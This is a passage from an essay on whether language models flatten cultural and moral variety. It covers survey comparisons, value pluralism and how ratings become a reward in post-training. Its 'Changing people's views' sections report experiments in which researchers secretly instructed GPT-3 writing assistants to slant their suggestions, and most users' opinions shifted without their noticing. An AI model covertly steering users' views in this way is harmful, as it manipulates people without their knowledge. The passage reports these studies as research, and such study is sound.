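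The contradiction probably comes from a misread sign. The appendix subtracts the model's score from the people's score, so a negative result means that the model is more permissive. The results section interprets the sign this way for suicide, prostitution and the death penalty, but the opposite way for the personal questions. The permissive reading is therefore more likely. It also fits an example from Wang and colleagues, in which people in the Arabic-speaking sample agreed that homosexuality is never justifiable, while ChatGPT answered "strongly disagree" in Arabic, Chinese and English.

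The results and discussion sections conflict more mildly over suicide, prostitution and the death penalty. The model was consistently more accepting of these than people outside the WEIRD countries, according to the results section, but the discussion section reports no strong or systematic distortion along cultural lines.

The fourth group contains only the question about political violence. People nearly everywhere reject it, but the model's answers ranged from rejection to the middle of the scale and beyond, so countries looked more different than they are. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model interpreted "political violence" differently from one language to another. Chance could also have contributed. If a model is equally likely to answer 1 or 5 in each of two languages, the averages of ten answers will still differ by about 0.7 points on average. Chance can't explain the convergence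 on other questions, because random variation makes averages differ more.

The surveys cover the same actions everywhere, which limits what such a comparison can detect. They leave out questions that would make little sense in other countries, such as whether it is justifiable to stay at home during *gotong royong*, Indonesian communal work. A model could therefore match Indonesian opinion on all 13 questions without understanding the obligation to take part.

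### Fluency without cultural fit

National averages can also conceal disagreement. If half a country answers 1 and the other half 10, the average is 5.5, and a model that always answers 5 or 6 matches it even though nobody gave those answers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, therefore compared the shares of people for and against each position. They had models write out replies from an imagined survey of random people on a topic, and a second model counted the replies for and against. The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and named no country. The researchers then correlated the model's shares with those in the real surveys.

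Models with better language skills did not reliably match people's opinions more closely. Among Google's Gemma models, those with higher scores on language tests matched opinion more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. The more capable OpenAI models matched Dutch opinion less well, and there was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese. The published version by Rystrøm and colleagues adds the OLMo models, whose results were also inconsistent.

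The best predictor of cultural fit was self-consistency, the correlation between a model's repeated answers on the same topics. Repeated samples of real survey respondents had correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, and the models scored lower. Inconsistency limits how well a model can match anyone. A model with a self-consistency of only 0.36 can't be expected to have a correlation with public opinion above about 0.6 (the square root of 0.36), even if its underlying tendencies match perfectly. Rystrøm and colleagues found a highest match of around 0.4, so some of the apparent cultural mismatch is probably noise.

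Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, so they can be used to test whether a model's values come from its pre-training text or from post-training, which is mostly in English. If the values come from pre-training, Danish answers should resemble Danish opinion, and if they come from post-training, the answers should look more American. Five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion when answering in Dutch, and three of the six did so in Danish, but none did in Portuguese. The differences are also hard to measure because opinions in most of these countries already correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95.

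A model that writes fluent Danish might still fit Danish culture poorly, because it can learn grammar from translated American text but not what Danes disagree about. *CultureScope* (2025), which tests cultural understanding, found that performance in Spanish and Chinese depended on cultural knowledge rather than on language knowledge alone. Longer reasoning did not reliably make up for missing knowledge.

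More recent models still have this problem with facts. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions written by native speakers in 11 language groups, and found that models can perform well across languages and still have large gaps in local knowledge. The models were often highly confident about unfamiliar cultures, so users had little warning, and letting the models look things up helped unevenly. But MSQA tests knowledge rather than values, and the comparisons with values surveys used no models from 2026. A model may also be able to report what most Indonesians think and still give a different answer by default. The chatbots, for example, could define *malu* but treated it as a private emotion in their advice.

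A close match to local opinion is not necessarily desirable. Whether a chatbot should repeat a national majority's view of homosexuality depends on which values developers ought to aim for, which cannot be determined by survey.

### Values that change in a summary

Models can alter moral judgments even when not asked for an opinion. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 in which an early version of GPT-3 summarized laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. The researchers chose texts whose values differed from those of the American mainstream.

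GPT-3 summarized the opening of a 1996 Australian firearms act, which describes gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety, as a warning of "the confiscation of all firearms, and the end of the right to self-defense" and a call for Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the bill. It also turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration. Its summaries of United Nations and UNESCO texts preserved the original values better, perhaps because negotiators from many countries had already agreed on the wording.

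The firearms summary may reflect GPT-3's training text more than how models summarize. This version had little post-training, and more than 93 percent of its training text was in English. It may have continued the passage instead of summarizing it, since American web pages that quote a gun law often go on to protest against it. Current assistants follow instructions to summarize much better.

The study also can't show how common such changes were. The researchers ran each English text six times and texts in other languages ten to twelve times, then discussed the outputs as a group and chose illustrative examples. They compare their method to beachcombing and argue that even a rare reversal matters in a system with many users. They are right, but a reversal in one summary out of six would have very different consequences from a reversal in all six. A stronger test would have current models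 summarize American and foreign texts on the same issues, and have readers who didn't know the aim of the study judge which values each summary favoured. If the American texts changed just as much, the cause would be inaccurate summarizing rather than a pull towards American values.

### Changing people's views

Most of the evidence that models change people's opinions comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately slanted a writing assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. All participants then answered a survey about their own views.

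The suggestions substantially changed what people wrote, by about 0.5 standard deviations. Their survey answers changed less, by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Of those who used the favourable assistant, 45 percent said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Few users noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those whose views the assistant supported found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose views it contradicted.

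AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that the team had repeated the effect on another topic and was studying how long it lasts. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues later ran two further experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

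In the first of these experiments, people wrote about standardized tests in education. Those who received slanted suggestions moved nearly half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. This shift also occurred among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

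The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how much each person's opinion had changed. They warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the change in opinion.

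The researchers did not measure how long the changes lasted. Measuring opinions weeks before the task gives a better baseline but does not show whether the changes persist in the weeks after it. Jakesch and colleagues thought the effect of their experiment was "likely transient", and partly for that reason considered the harm to participants minimal.

How long a change lasts may depend on its cause, and Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on several possible causes. People may adjust their stated view to fit what they have just written, infer their view from it, or have the suggested arguments fresh in mind. People could easily forget a suggested argument within days, while those who conclude from what they wrote that they oppose the death penalty might look for further reasons to oppose it.

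### Topics that writers did not choose

Suggestions can also influence which points a person considers. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment on social media. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say, so they began by considering whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's cheerful tone and argued against its points, but still wrote about the topics it had raised.

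In the 1,291 sessions, people had 3.97 times the odds of writing about a topic if they had seen at least one suggestion about it. For text that they typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. If a fifth of writers would otherwise have mentioned addiction in their own words, this increase would raise that share to about 29 percent. This is some evidence that suggestions also affect the sentences people write themselves, which the earlier comparison of essays written with GPT-3 and InstructGPT did not show.

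However, the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so writers also influenced the suggestions. Someone who had begun to write about addiction, for example, would see more suggestions about addiction. The random assignment of a favourable or critical assistant avoids this problem, and it also affected people's topics. Users of the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and users of the favourable one wrote more about keeping in touch with friends and the wider world.

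The two assistants therefore moved their two groups of users apart. A slanted assistant makes its own users more alike, but society as a whole converges only if most assistants lean the same way. Different models give similar answers, which suggests that most assistants might lean the same way, though probably much less strongly than these two, which the researchers had instructed to favor a particular side.

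### From one session to whole countries

The convergence argument combines both kinds of evidence. An opinion piece by Yalda Daryani and colleagues, described in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, draws on a review of earlier studies. It argues that models favour values such as individual freedom over tradition, authority and community, and may be standardizing how people reason and understand culture. None of the opinion experiments described here compared how far apart two countries' opinions were before and after people used a model.

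A model can change people's opinions in one session without narrowing such a gap. Suppose that on a ten-point scale, average acceptance of divorce is 4 in one country and 8 in another. If a model moves everyone up by 0.2 points, the averages become 4.2 and 8.2, and the gap is still 4. To narrow the gap, the model has to move people further the more they disagree with it, as when everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards its position.

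The experiments give some reason to doubt that people move this way, because people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. Suppose the model's position on divorce is 9, and the more accepting country moves up by 0.3 points but the less accepting one by only 0.1. The gap between the countries then grows from 4 to 4.2, even though both have moved towards the model.

How much repeated use adds up depends on how quickly each change fades. If every session moves a person a fraction k of the remaining distance towards the model's position, and a fraction f of the accumulated change fades before the next session, the lasting change settles at this share of the original distance:

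s = (1 − f)k / (1 − (1 − f)(1 − k))

If k were 0.1, for illustration, and a tenth of the change faded between sessions, people would end up 47 percent of the way to the model's position. If half of it faded, they would end up only 9 percent of the way there. With no fading, they would eventually reach the model's position. The effect of one session is therefore compatible with almost any long-term result, and the most important missing measurement is how long that effect lasts.

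The experiments also differ from everyday use in ways that could raise or lower the measured effect. Their assistants were far more one-sided than ordinary ones, but participants used them only once, while many people use a chatbot every day. Jakesch and colleagues studied only Americans writing in English, so their results don't show how an Indonesian would respond to an assistant in Indonesian. People can also defer to a model openly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad, and when a biased AI system gave the opposite answer, they switched to it about a third of the time. But people may give up a judgment about faces far more readily than a moral conviction.

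A long-term study would need at least two countries with clearly different views, such as Indonesia and Denmark. In each, researchers would randomly assign some people to use an ordinary assistant in their own language for a year and others to go without one. A third group could use an assistant adapted to local opinion, which would show whether any effect came from the model's particular values or from writing with help. The survey should include the standard questions about divorce or euthanasia, as well as questions by local researchers about obligations such as *gotong royong*.

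The study would look for a smaller gap between the countries among users than among non-users. Detecting this takes many people because it means comparing two differences. With n users and n non-users in each country, the uncertainty (standard error) is about 2/√n standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a narrowing of 0.1 standard deviations, the study would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups. Measuring everyone's opinions beforehand could roughly halve that number if people's answers were fairly stable over time.

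Opinions also spread through conversation, so a neighbour's assistant might indirectly influence a participant who doesn't have one. Assigning whole towns rather than individuals would reduce this problem but require a larger sample. The researchers should survey everyone again several months after withdrawing the assistants. If the gap between the countries returned to its old size, the models would have influenced people only while they used them.

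## What value pluralism stands to lose

If a year of using chatbots brought Indonesian and Danish opinions on divorce closer together, some people would call it a loss and others progress, depending on whether they thought the difference was worth having.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which cannot be reduced to one or always ranked in the same order. Its best-known defender was Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas at Oxford. Bernard Williams (1998), in *Berlin, Isaiah (1909–97)*, suggested that value pluralism may be Berlin's most original contribution to philosophy, although Berlin argued for it more through historical examples than theory.

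Berlin defined pluralism against monism, the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that this answer can be reliably found, and that all the true answers are compatible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Isaiah Berlin*, he held that genuine values can conflict even when everyone understands them correctly. A judge who shows mercy to a thief may give up some justice. Even if she decides well, something of value is lost, and she has no common unit for weighing mercy against justice.

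Philosophers dispute whether Berlin thought such values could be compared at all. On a moderate reading, no scale or fixed ranking covers every case, but people can still reason about which value matters more in a particular case. On a radical reading, people can only choose between the values. The moderate reading is more plausible and fits Berlin's remark that in such conflicts "the concrete situation is almost everything". Vocabulary has some importance on this reading, because people who reason case by case need concepts precise enough to describe each case.

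### Pluralism is not relativism

Relativism holds that moral judgments are valid only relative to a person or a culture. Berlin compared it to one person liking milk in coffee and another not, with nothing more to discuss. In a passage that appears in Shunya's Notes' *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), he replied that the values people can pursue while remaining recognizably human are limited in number, "74, or perhaps 122, or 26". Someone who doesn't pursue one of these values can still understand why another person does.

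The coffee example isn't entirely convincing, since people who drink their coffee black easily understand a preference for milk. Berlin seems to have meant a stronger kind of understanding. A mother who puts her family first can still feel the appeal of a monk's devotion, because she values devotion too. Pluralists can also condemn what they understand. Berlin thought slavery was wrong whatever the local customs.

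Homogenization threatens people's ability to recognize certain values and to learn from those who rank them differently. Berlin sympathized with the philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who condemned ancient Rome for crushing the cultures of Asia Minor. Berlin wrote that the Cappadocians, one of the peoples of that region, "might, after all, have contributed something valuable". Pluralism itself would still be true if everyone spoke only English, because mercy would still conflict with justice.

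The argument that language models could cause such a loss has four premises:

1. People grasp some values through thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once.
2. Thick concepts survive by being used.
3. Model mediation replaces them with near equivalents.
4. A world with fewer of them is worse.

### Values and thick concepts

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, the term "thick concept", which Bernard Williams introduced in 1985, covers concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage. "Wrong" is a thin concept because it condemns an act but hardly describes it, while "cruel" also condemns but applies only to acts of a certain kind. Williams held that the facts guide the use of thick concepts and that these concepts guide action. For example, the cruelty of a joke is often a reason not to tell it.

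*Malu* is a good candidate because it describes a person's place among others and implies something about how to behave. *Gotong royong* is less clear because it names a practice, but when a neighbourhood head uses it for Sunday's work on the drains, he usually means that the neighbours ought to come.

John McDowell argued that nobody can master such a concept from a neutral description alone. He imagined an outsider trying to predict when members of a moral community will apply one of their words for a virtue. The outsider may know every past use and still misjudge new cases unless he understands why the members care about the distinction. The chatbots that defined *malu* as a social feeling but treated it as a private one in their advice resemble this outsider.

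Other philosophers think a thick concept can be split into a description and an evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* cites Stephan Burton's proposal that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". If he is right, a long enough English phrase could give the meaning of *malu*. But the phrase would not specify which instances count, so a learner would still need many examples from people who use the word. Whichever side is right, then, the premise holds in practice for some values, though not for all, since nobody needs a special concept to see that hunger is bad.

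### Davidson's objection

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that it makes no sense to think of each culture as living in a mental world closed to outsiders, as talk of lost concepts can suggest. He associated conceptual schemes with languages, so that two languages express the same scheme if each can be translated into the other. A completely different scheme would then require a language whose speakers say mostly true things that we could never translate.

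Davidson denied that we can understand truth in a foreign language apart from translation. He relied on a test by the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for Indonesian, written in English, must produce a statement like this for every Indonesian sentence:

"Salju itu putih" is true if and only if snow is white.

A Tarski-style theory of truth for German includes sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white," in which the second half translates the first. We could not state such a theory without translations, so we could not recognize a conceptual scheme as "largely true but untranslatable." An interpreter also has to assume that speakers are right about most ordinary things, or there is no way to begin working out what their words mean.

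The objection defeats the idea of sealed mental worlds, but the argument about thick concepts doesn't depend on that idea. Davidson accepted that one language may have a simple term with no match in another. He thought such gaps were intelligible when they were local, because people can explain what is missing using the parts of the language that do translate. He noted that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who claimed that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant. English has a local gap where Indonesian has *gotong royong*, and a few English sentences explain the term reasonably well.

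Davidson also argued, more troublingly, that no clear line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. Suppose an Indonesian describes a clean-up ordered by an official as *gotong royong*, and a Dane who has learned that the phrase means "mutual help" says it was not. They might disagree about the clean-up, or they might mean different things by the phrase. Further questions, such as whether the Indonesian would use the phrase for forced labour under the Japanese occupation, may make one interpretation more natural. But according to Davidson, no principle or evidence can compel a choice between them. The distinction between homogenization of concepts and homogenization of opinion is therefore useful but has no sharp boundary, and nobody should expect an exact count of lost concepts.

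### Ready use

The most defensible version of the worry is that people lose the ready use of a concept, even though they could still express it at length. Davidson himself wrote that "what comes easily in one language may come hard in another". An English speaker can explain the obligations behind *gotong royong*, but a full explanation would be awkward on a weekly notice or in a quarrel about who didn't come, where an Indonesian needs only two words.

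A short word also lets people assume that others will see the point. A mother who tells her son that he should feel *malu* doesn't have to defend a theory of respect first. But a ready word makes it easier to pass judgment without thinking.

How much the world loses when a concept falls out of everyday use depends on whether other languages have a similar one. Norwegians call a day of unpaid communal work *dugnad*, so a good Norwegian translation of the Indonesian *gotong royong* might need little explanation. If Indonesians stopped using the term, they would lose a concept with its own history, but the value of neighbours working together would survive elsewhere. People also coin or borrow words when they need them often enough. The loss is therefore serious mainly when no other language has a similar concept, or when the people who need it have little influence over the common vocabulary.

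### Explaining concepts in English

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued in several books, including *English: Meaning and Culture* and *Imprisoned in English*, that English carries assumptions its speakers rarely notice. One of her examples is "fair", which English speakers apply to things as different as games and taxes. She argues that the concept is a product of English-speaking culture and has no exact equivalent in most other languages. If she is right, explaining *gotong royong* as a fair exchange of labour would replace one culture's concept with another's, even though it looks like a neutral definition.

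Her remedy is to explain concepts using a few dozen simple words, such as "people", "do", "good", "bad", "think" and "because", which she and her colleagues believe have counterparts in every language. A rough explanation of *gotong royong* in this spirit might read:

- Many people live in the same place.
- Sometimes these people do something with one another because it is good for all of them.
- They think: "If I do this now, these people will do something good for me some time after this."
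- If someone does not do it, the others can think something bad about this person.

Wierzbicka's method makes her criticism of English less pessimistic. If it works, English contains a small core of words that can explain any concept, and the hidden assumptions are mostly in the rest of the vocabulary. Some linguists doubt that every language has all these simple words. If they are right, her explanations are less neutral than she supposes, though they may still be better than "cooperation". But even a perfect explanation would take four sentences, so people could still express the concept, but not as readily as before.

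The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu was concerned with the effects of doing abstract thinking in a colonial language. He called for conceptual decolonization, in which African philosophers examine the concepts they absorbed through an education in English or French instead of accepting them by default. He recommended restating a philosophical problem in one's own language to see whether it still made sense.

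One of Wiredu's examples is the theory that a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact. In Akan, his first language, people naturally express both "it is true" and "it is a fact" by saying that something is so. Restated in Akan, the theory amounts to little more than saying that what is so is so. Wiredu inferred that part of the problem depended on English, but not that Akan must be right, because a language can also make a real problem hard to see, and he wanted arguments that speakers of either language could assess. He also thought people could understand concepts they couldn't translate, much as a bilingual can know what *malu* means without having an English word for it.

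Wiredu's test requires a language whose own concepts are still in use. If Ghanaian students discussed philosophy with a chatbot whose Akan closely followed English patterns, restating a problem in Akan could simply reproduce the English problem in Akan words. Students would find this English influence harder to notice than that of an English textbook, because the chatbot would be writing in Akan. Whether any chatbot's Akan has this effect is an open question.

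### How a concept goes out of use

Thick concepts depend on the practices that make them useful. "Chaste" matters within a certain kind of sexual morality, and people who reject that morality rarely use the word except to describe the past. Williams thought that people who reflected critically on a traditional way of life could lose its concepts, and even the moral knowledge they had expressed with them. Other philosophers reply that people can put a concept aside without losing it. English readers still understand "chaste" in old novels, and some use it mockingly.

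People can still understand a concept long after it has stopped guiding anyone's conduct. Dictionaries and novels can preserve that understanding, but the concept will keep guiding conduct only if children hear adults apply it to new cases, including disputed ones.

The evidence that models replace culturally specific concepts comes mostly from translation, where they often choose a generic expression. When a program translates the Indonesian term *gotong royong* as "cooperation" for a Turkish reader, the reader misses a chance to learn the concept, but Indonesians go on using it as before. Models could change Indonesians' own usage only by influencing what Indonesians write, read or do in Indonesian.

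There is much less evidence for that. The experiment with descriptions of Diwali was in English and lasted a single session, and Barkin did not measure whether anyone followed the chatbots' advice about *malu*. If many young Indonesians did, the word *malu* might stay as common as ever while the value it names changed from something they cultivate into something they try to overcome.

### Having no word for one's own experience

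Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes how lacking a concept can harm someone. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly molested her. She left, and when she applied for unemployment benefits in the 1970s, she had no accepted name for what had driven her out, so she cited personal reasons and was turned down. Women who met to discuss such experiences settled on the name "sexual harassment". Fricker calls Wood's situation a hermeneutical injustice because women had had too little influence on shared concepts, which made an important part of her experience hard to understand and communicate.

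Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, lists hermeneutical injustice among the possible harms of homogenization and warns that people will become less able to interpret their own experience if models offer too little diversity. One of Fricker's conditions seems to apply, since most Indonesians have very little say in how a few foreign companies' models use *malu*. But an Indonesian who feels *malu* has a word for it, and her family understands her. A chatbot that tells her to build confidence has failed to use a concept she already has. Gaile Pohlhaus and other philosophers have described a similar problem between people, in which a marginalized group has suitable concepts but more powerful people ignore those concepts. That description fits the present evidence better than Wood's case does.

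Fricker's example also gives a reason to welcome the spread of concepts across languages. "Sexual harassment" travelled from American English to much of the world, and Indonesians now speak of *pelecehan seksual*. This made their vocabulary more like the American one, but it also gave people in Wood's position a way to explain what had happened to them.

### Reasons to value variety

Whether a world with fewer thick concepts is worse depends on why variety is valuable. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended "experiments in living" partly because they let everyone see which ways of life are worth adopting. This is separate from his argument that open dissent exposes errors. On this view, variety is valuable for what outsiders can learn from it. That is a good reason to want translations that explain *gotong royong*, since outsiders can't learn from a practice they don't understand,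 but it gives little reason to keep every practice going, because some experiments fail.

Mill also argued that people, like plants, cannot all thrive in the same climate. A young woman who dislikes her village's way of life benefits from having another within reach. If each village is uniform but different from the next, she has fewer alternatives within reach than she would in one mixed city, unless she is free to move and knows what the other villages are like.

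Variety may also matter to the members of a culture because they understand their own lives partly through its concepts. Joseph Raz has written that everyone has an interest in being fully integrated into a cultural group. Kenan Malik asks in reply whether Galileo would have challenged the Church, or Salman Rushdie written *The Satanic Verses*, if they had been fully integrated, according to Reason's *Either People Have Rights or They Have Uniforms*. Malik's examples count against full integration, but most people still need some shared concepts to make sense of their choices, including the choice to rebel. A grandmother whose grandchildren no longer know what she means by *malu* has lost something, even if they are happier without the concept.

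Finally, some people value variety in itself, as others value the existence of a rare orchid they will never see. This reason applies even to a concept that scholars have recorded perfectly and that nobody uses or would use if they knew of it. If the disappearance of such a concept from life still makes the world worse, the reason has to be the loss of variety itself. It is awkward to cite Berlin in support of this view, because he thought that individual human beings matter most and that it is evil to sacrifice them to abstractions, and "the diversity of cultures" can easily become an abstraction.

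### Choice and mixture

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who grew up in Kumasi, Ghana, accepts value pluralism but rejects much of what people do in the name of preserving cultures. His argument in *The Case for Contamination* (2006) starts from individuals rather than peoples. He values variety because people are entitled to options, and he thinks nobody should have to remain in a way of life for the sake of global diversity. He sympathizes with Asante farmers who are sad that their children are leaving the land, but he would not make the children stay.

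Appiah also doubts that there is a pure culture to protect. Asante weavers have always made kente, the best-known traditional cloth of his home region, with imported silk. Many "traditional" West African prints derive from Javanese batiks that the Dutch began selling there in the nineteenth century. In a passage reproduced by Quondam, Appiah writes that living cultures change from one mixture to another. Nationalists and occupiers similarly reshaped *gotong royong* in the twentieth century, so anyone who wanted to preserve it would have to choose a version.

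Jeremy Waldron defended a life that mixes cultures in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), taking Rushdie as his model. He accepted that people need cultural materials to give their choices meaning, but denied that these must all come from one culture. He also warned that real communities "do not come ready-packaged" and that both old hatreds and old traditions hold them together.

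These arguments show that groups can gain by becoming more alike. Suppose that Indonesians readily use concepts A and B, while Danes use B and C. If each group borrows the concept it lacks, both gain one and end up with A, B and C. If each instead drops the concept the other lacks, both lose one and are left with only B. A measure of homogenization would give the same result in both cases, because the difference between the groups falls to zero.

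The spread of "ubuntu" is closer to the first case. The word comes from the Nguni languages of southern Africa and refers to the humanity that people have through their relations with others. Desmond Tutu explained it to audiences around the world, and English speakers now use it untranslated. Some use it to mean little more than kindness or teamwork, so the borrowed concept often loses some of its original meaning. They still know there is an African idea to ask about, which they would not if they had read "kindness" in a translation. Models could spread many more concepts this way if they kept such words and explained them.

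Some convergence is also moral progress. Few people regret that most of the world now condemns slavery, and a pluralist need not regret the decline of a concept such as "lewd" if the sexual morality behind it was mistaken. Appiah points out that UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity itself affirms human rights and freedom of expression, values that will become universal only if people make them so. But a culture doesn't necessarily improve by becoming more Western. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, Bhabha objects to judging minority cultures by Western liberalism because this hides their own traditions of reform. If a chatbot answers an Indonesian woman's complaint about her family only in the language of individual rights, she may not hear arguments that Indonesian reformers have already made and that her relatives might find harder to dismiss.

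Appiah's strongest evidence against the cultural imperialism thesis is that audiences interpret foreign material for themselves. Sipho, a Zulu student who watched the American soap opera *Days of Our Lives*, concluded that he should be able to talk to his father as a friend, but he rejected the American habit of putting elderly relatives in homes. Dutch viewers of *Dallas* took it as a reminder that money does not protect people from tragedy.

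This evidence applies less well to language models. Sipho knew that he was watching Americans and could ask which of their habits to adopt. A fluent answer in Indonesian can contain American assumptions without any sign of their origin, and a suggested phrase appears in the middle of the writer's own sentence. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, most people whose views the assistant supported did not notice the slant. People can't reject a foreign assumption that they don't recognize as foreign, or choose a concept that never comes up. Respect for individual choice therefore supports telling users about concepts such as *malu* and letting them decide, a much more modest aim than preserving a culture unchanged.

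### Which differences matter

Variety between cultures can shrink while variety within them grows. *Cultural Dissent*, a law article about conflicts inside cultural groups, describes modern society as becoming "increasingly homogeneous across cultures and heterogeneous within them". Appiah would welcome much of this because it gives individuals more options, but someone who values distinct cultures for themselves would see it mostly as a loss.

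Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a context, so the people affected by a model should specify which differences matter and how to measure them. To illustrate this, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. By default, the model wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the couples were same-sex, but making the nurse female changed little. A study that measured only the stories' plot or vocabulary could have missed these defaults.

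The choice also affects the numbers. The effective number of ideas, applied here to concepts, has a version that takes their similarity into account:

D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln(Σⱼ sᵢⱼ pⱼ))

Here pᵢ is concept i's share of uses, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of concepts i and j, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. Suppose writers use *gotong royong* half the time and "cooperation" the other half. If the similarity of the two is 0.8, D is about 1.1, and replacing every *gotong royong* with "cooperation" lowers D only slightly, to 1. If the similarity is 0.2, D starts at about 1.7, and the same replacement looks like a serious loss.

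The formula can't determine how similar the concepts are, and Indonesians may disagree about it. The head of the neighbourhood may think that "cooperation" leaves out the most important part, the duty to come. A student who spends every Sunday working on the drains may agree that the duty is lost and be glad.

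## Whose values alignment aims at

Suppose the neighbourhood head and the student who resents clearing the drains both ask a chatbot whether people ought to turn up for *gotong royong*. The developer can't stay out of the dispute, because even without further training the model would lean towards the views in the text it learned from. The alignment target is what the developer trains the model to follow, such as someone's instructions, preferences or values.

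### Six candidate targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six targets. They come apart if the student asks an assistant to get her out of Sunday's work:

- **Instructions:** the assistant does literally what she asked, even if the excuse it sends is rude.
- **Expressed intentions:** it writes an excuse that keeps her on good terms with the neighbours, as she obviously meant.
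- **Revealed preferences:** it infers from her past behaviour that she avoids such events, and offers an excuse before she asks.
- **Informed preferences:** it does what she would want if she knew, for example, that these neighbours plan to help her family move house.
- **Interests:** it does what is objectively good for her, which might mean encouraging her to go.
- **Values:** it does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that.

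Developers have relied heavily on preferences, which are relatively easy to collect. Gabriel gives three reasons for not deferring to them. People want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, such as the neighbourhood head's wish that the student would come. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have never had much may not ask for more.

The last target leaves open whether the individual or society defines what is right, which is what the student and the neighbourhood head disagree about. To settle such disputes, Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. Even if developers found the true theory, they could not convince everyone of it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He considers three ways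 to find fair principles.

One way to choose values for alignment is to look for principles that people already share, though for different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate. A review of 84 codes of AI ethics, which Gabriel cites, found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the codes disagreed about what the principles meant, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented among the places the codes came from.

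Another way to choose values is to ask what people would want behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would choose safety, some human control, and perhaps priority for the worst off. This is plausible but gives little guidance about Sunday.

The remaining way is to combine people's views by voting or some other rule. This can fail even in simple cases. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever answer the developer picks, a majority would prefer another.

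### How ratings become a reward

In practice most developers have combined views in a much cruder way, through the scoring model used in post-training. A common method assumes that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores r until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Suppose someone asks what to do about feeling *malu*. Answer A recommends building confidence, and answer B recommends making things right with the elders. Americans supply 70 percent of the ratings and choose A 90 percent of the time. Indonesians supply the other 30 percent and choose A 20 percent of the time. If the scoring model has no information about who is rating, training fits it to the pooled choices, in which A wins 69 percent of the time. This corresponds to a score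 difference of 0.8.

Further training then multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.8/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the two answers began equally likely and β is 1, the model will give answer A 69 percent of the time, as often as the pooled raters would choose it. If β is 0.1, the odds of A become about 3,000 to 1, and the model almost never gives the Indonesian answer. Averaging across raters can therefore turn a majority among them into near unanimity in the model's answers.

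One culture's values can also enter this procedure through the choice of raters, which is the most obvious route besides the averaging, and through the instructions raters receive. If an English guideline asks for answers that "respect the user's autonomy", an Indonesian rater who follows it may choose the advice about confidence even though she would never give it herself. Developers seldom publish these guidelines in full, so the effect is hard to measure.

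Translation can also bring American judgments into Indonesian training data. A developer with too few Indonesian ratings can translate an English question and its two answers into Indonesian and keep the American rater's choice. Raters are also limited to the answers they see. If a model writes four versions of the advice about confidence, even an all-Indonesian panel can't teach it to recommend anything else.

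### What broader samples show

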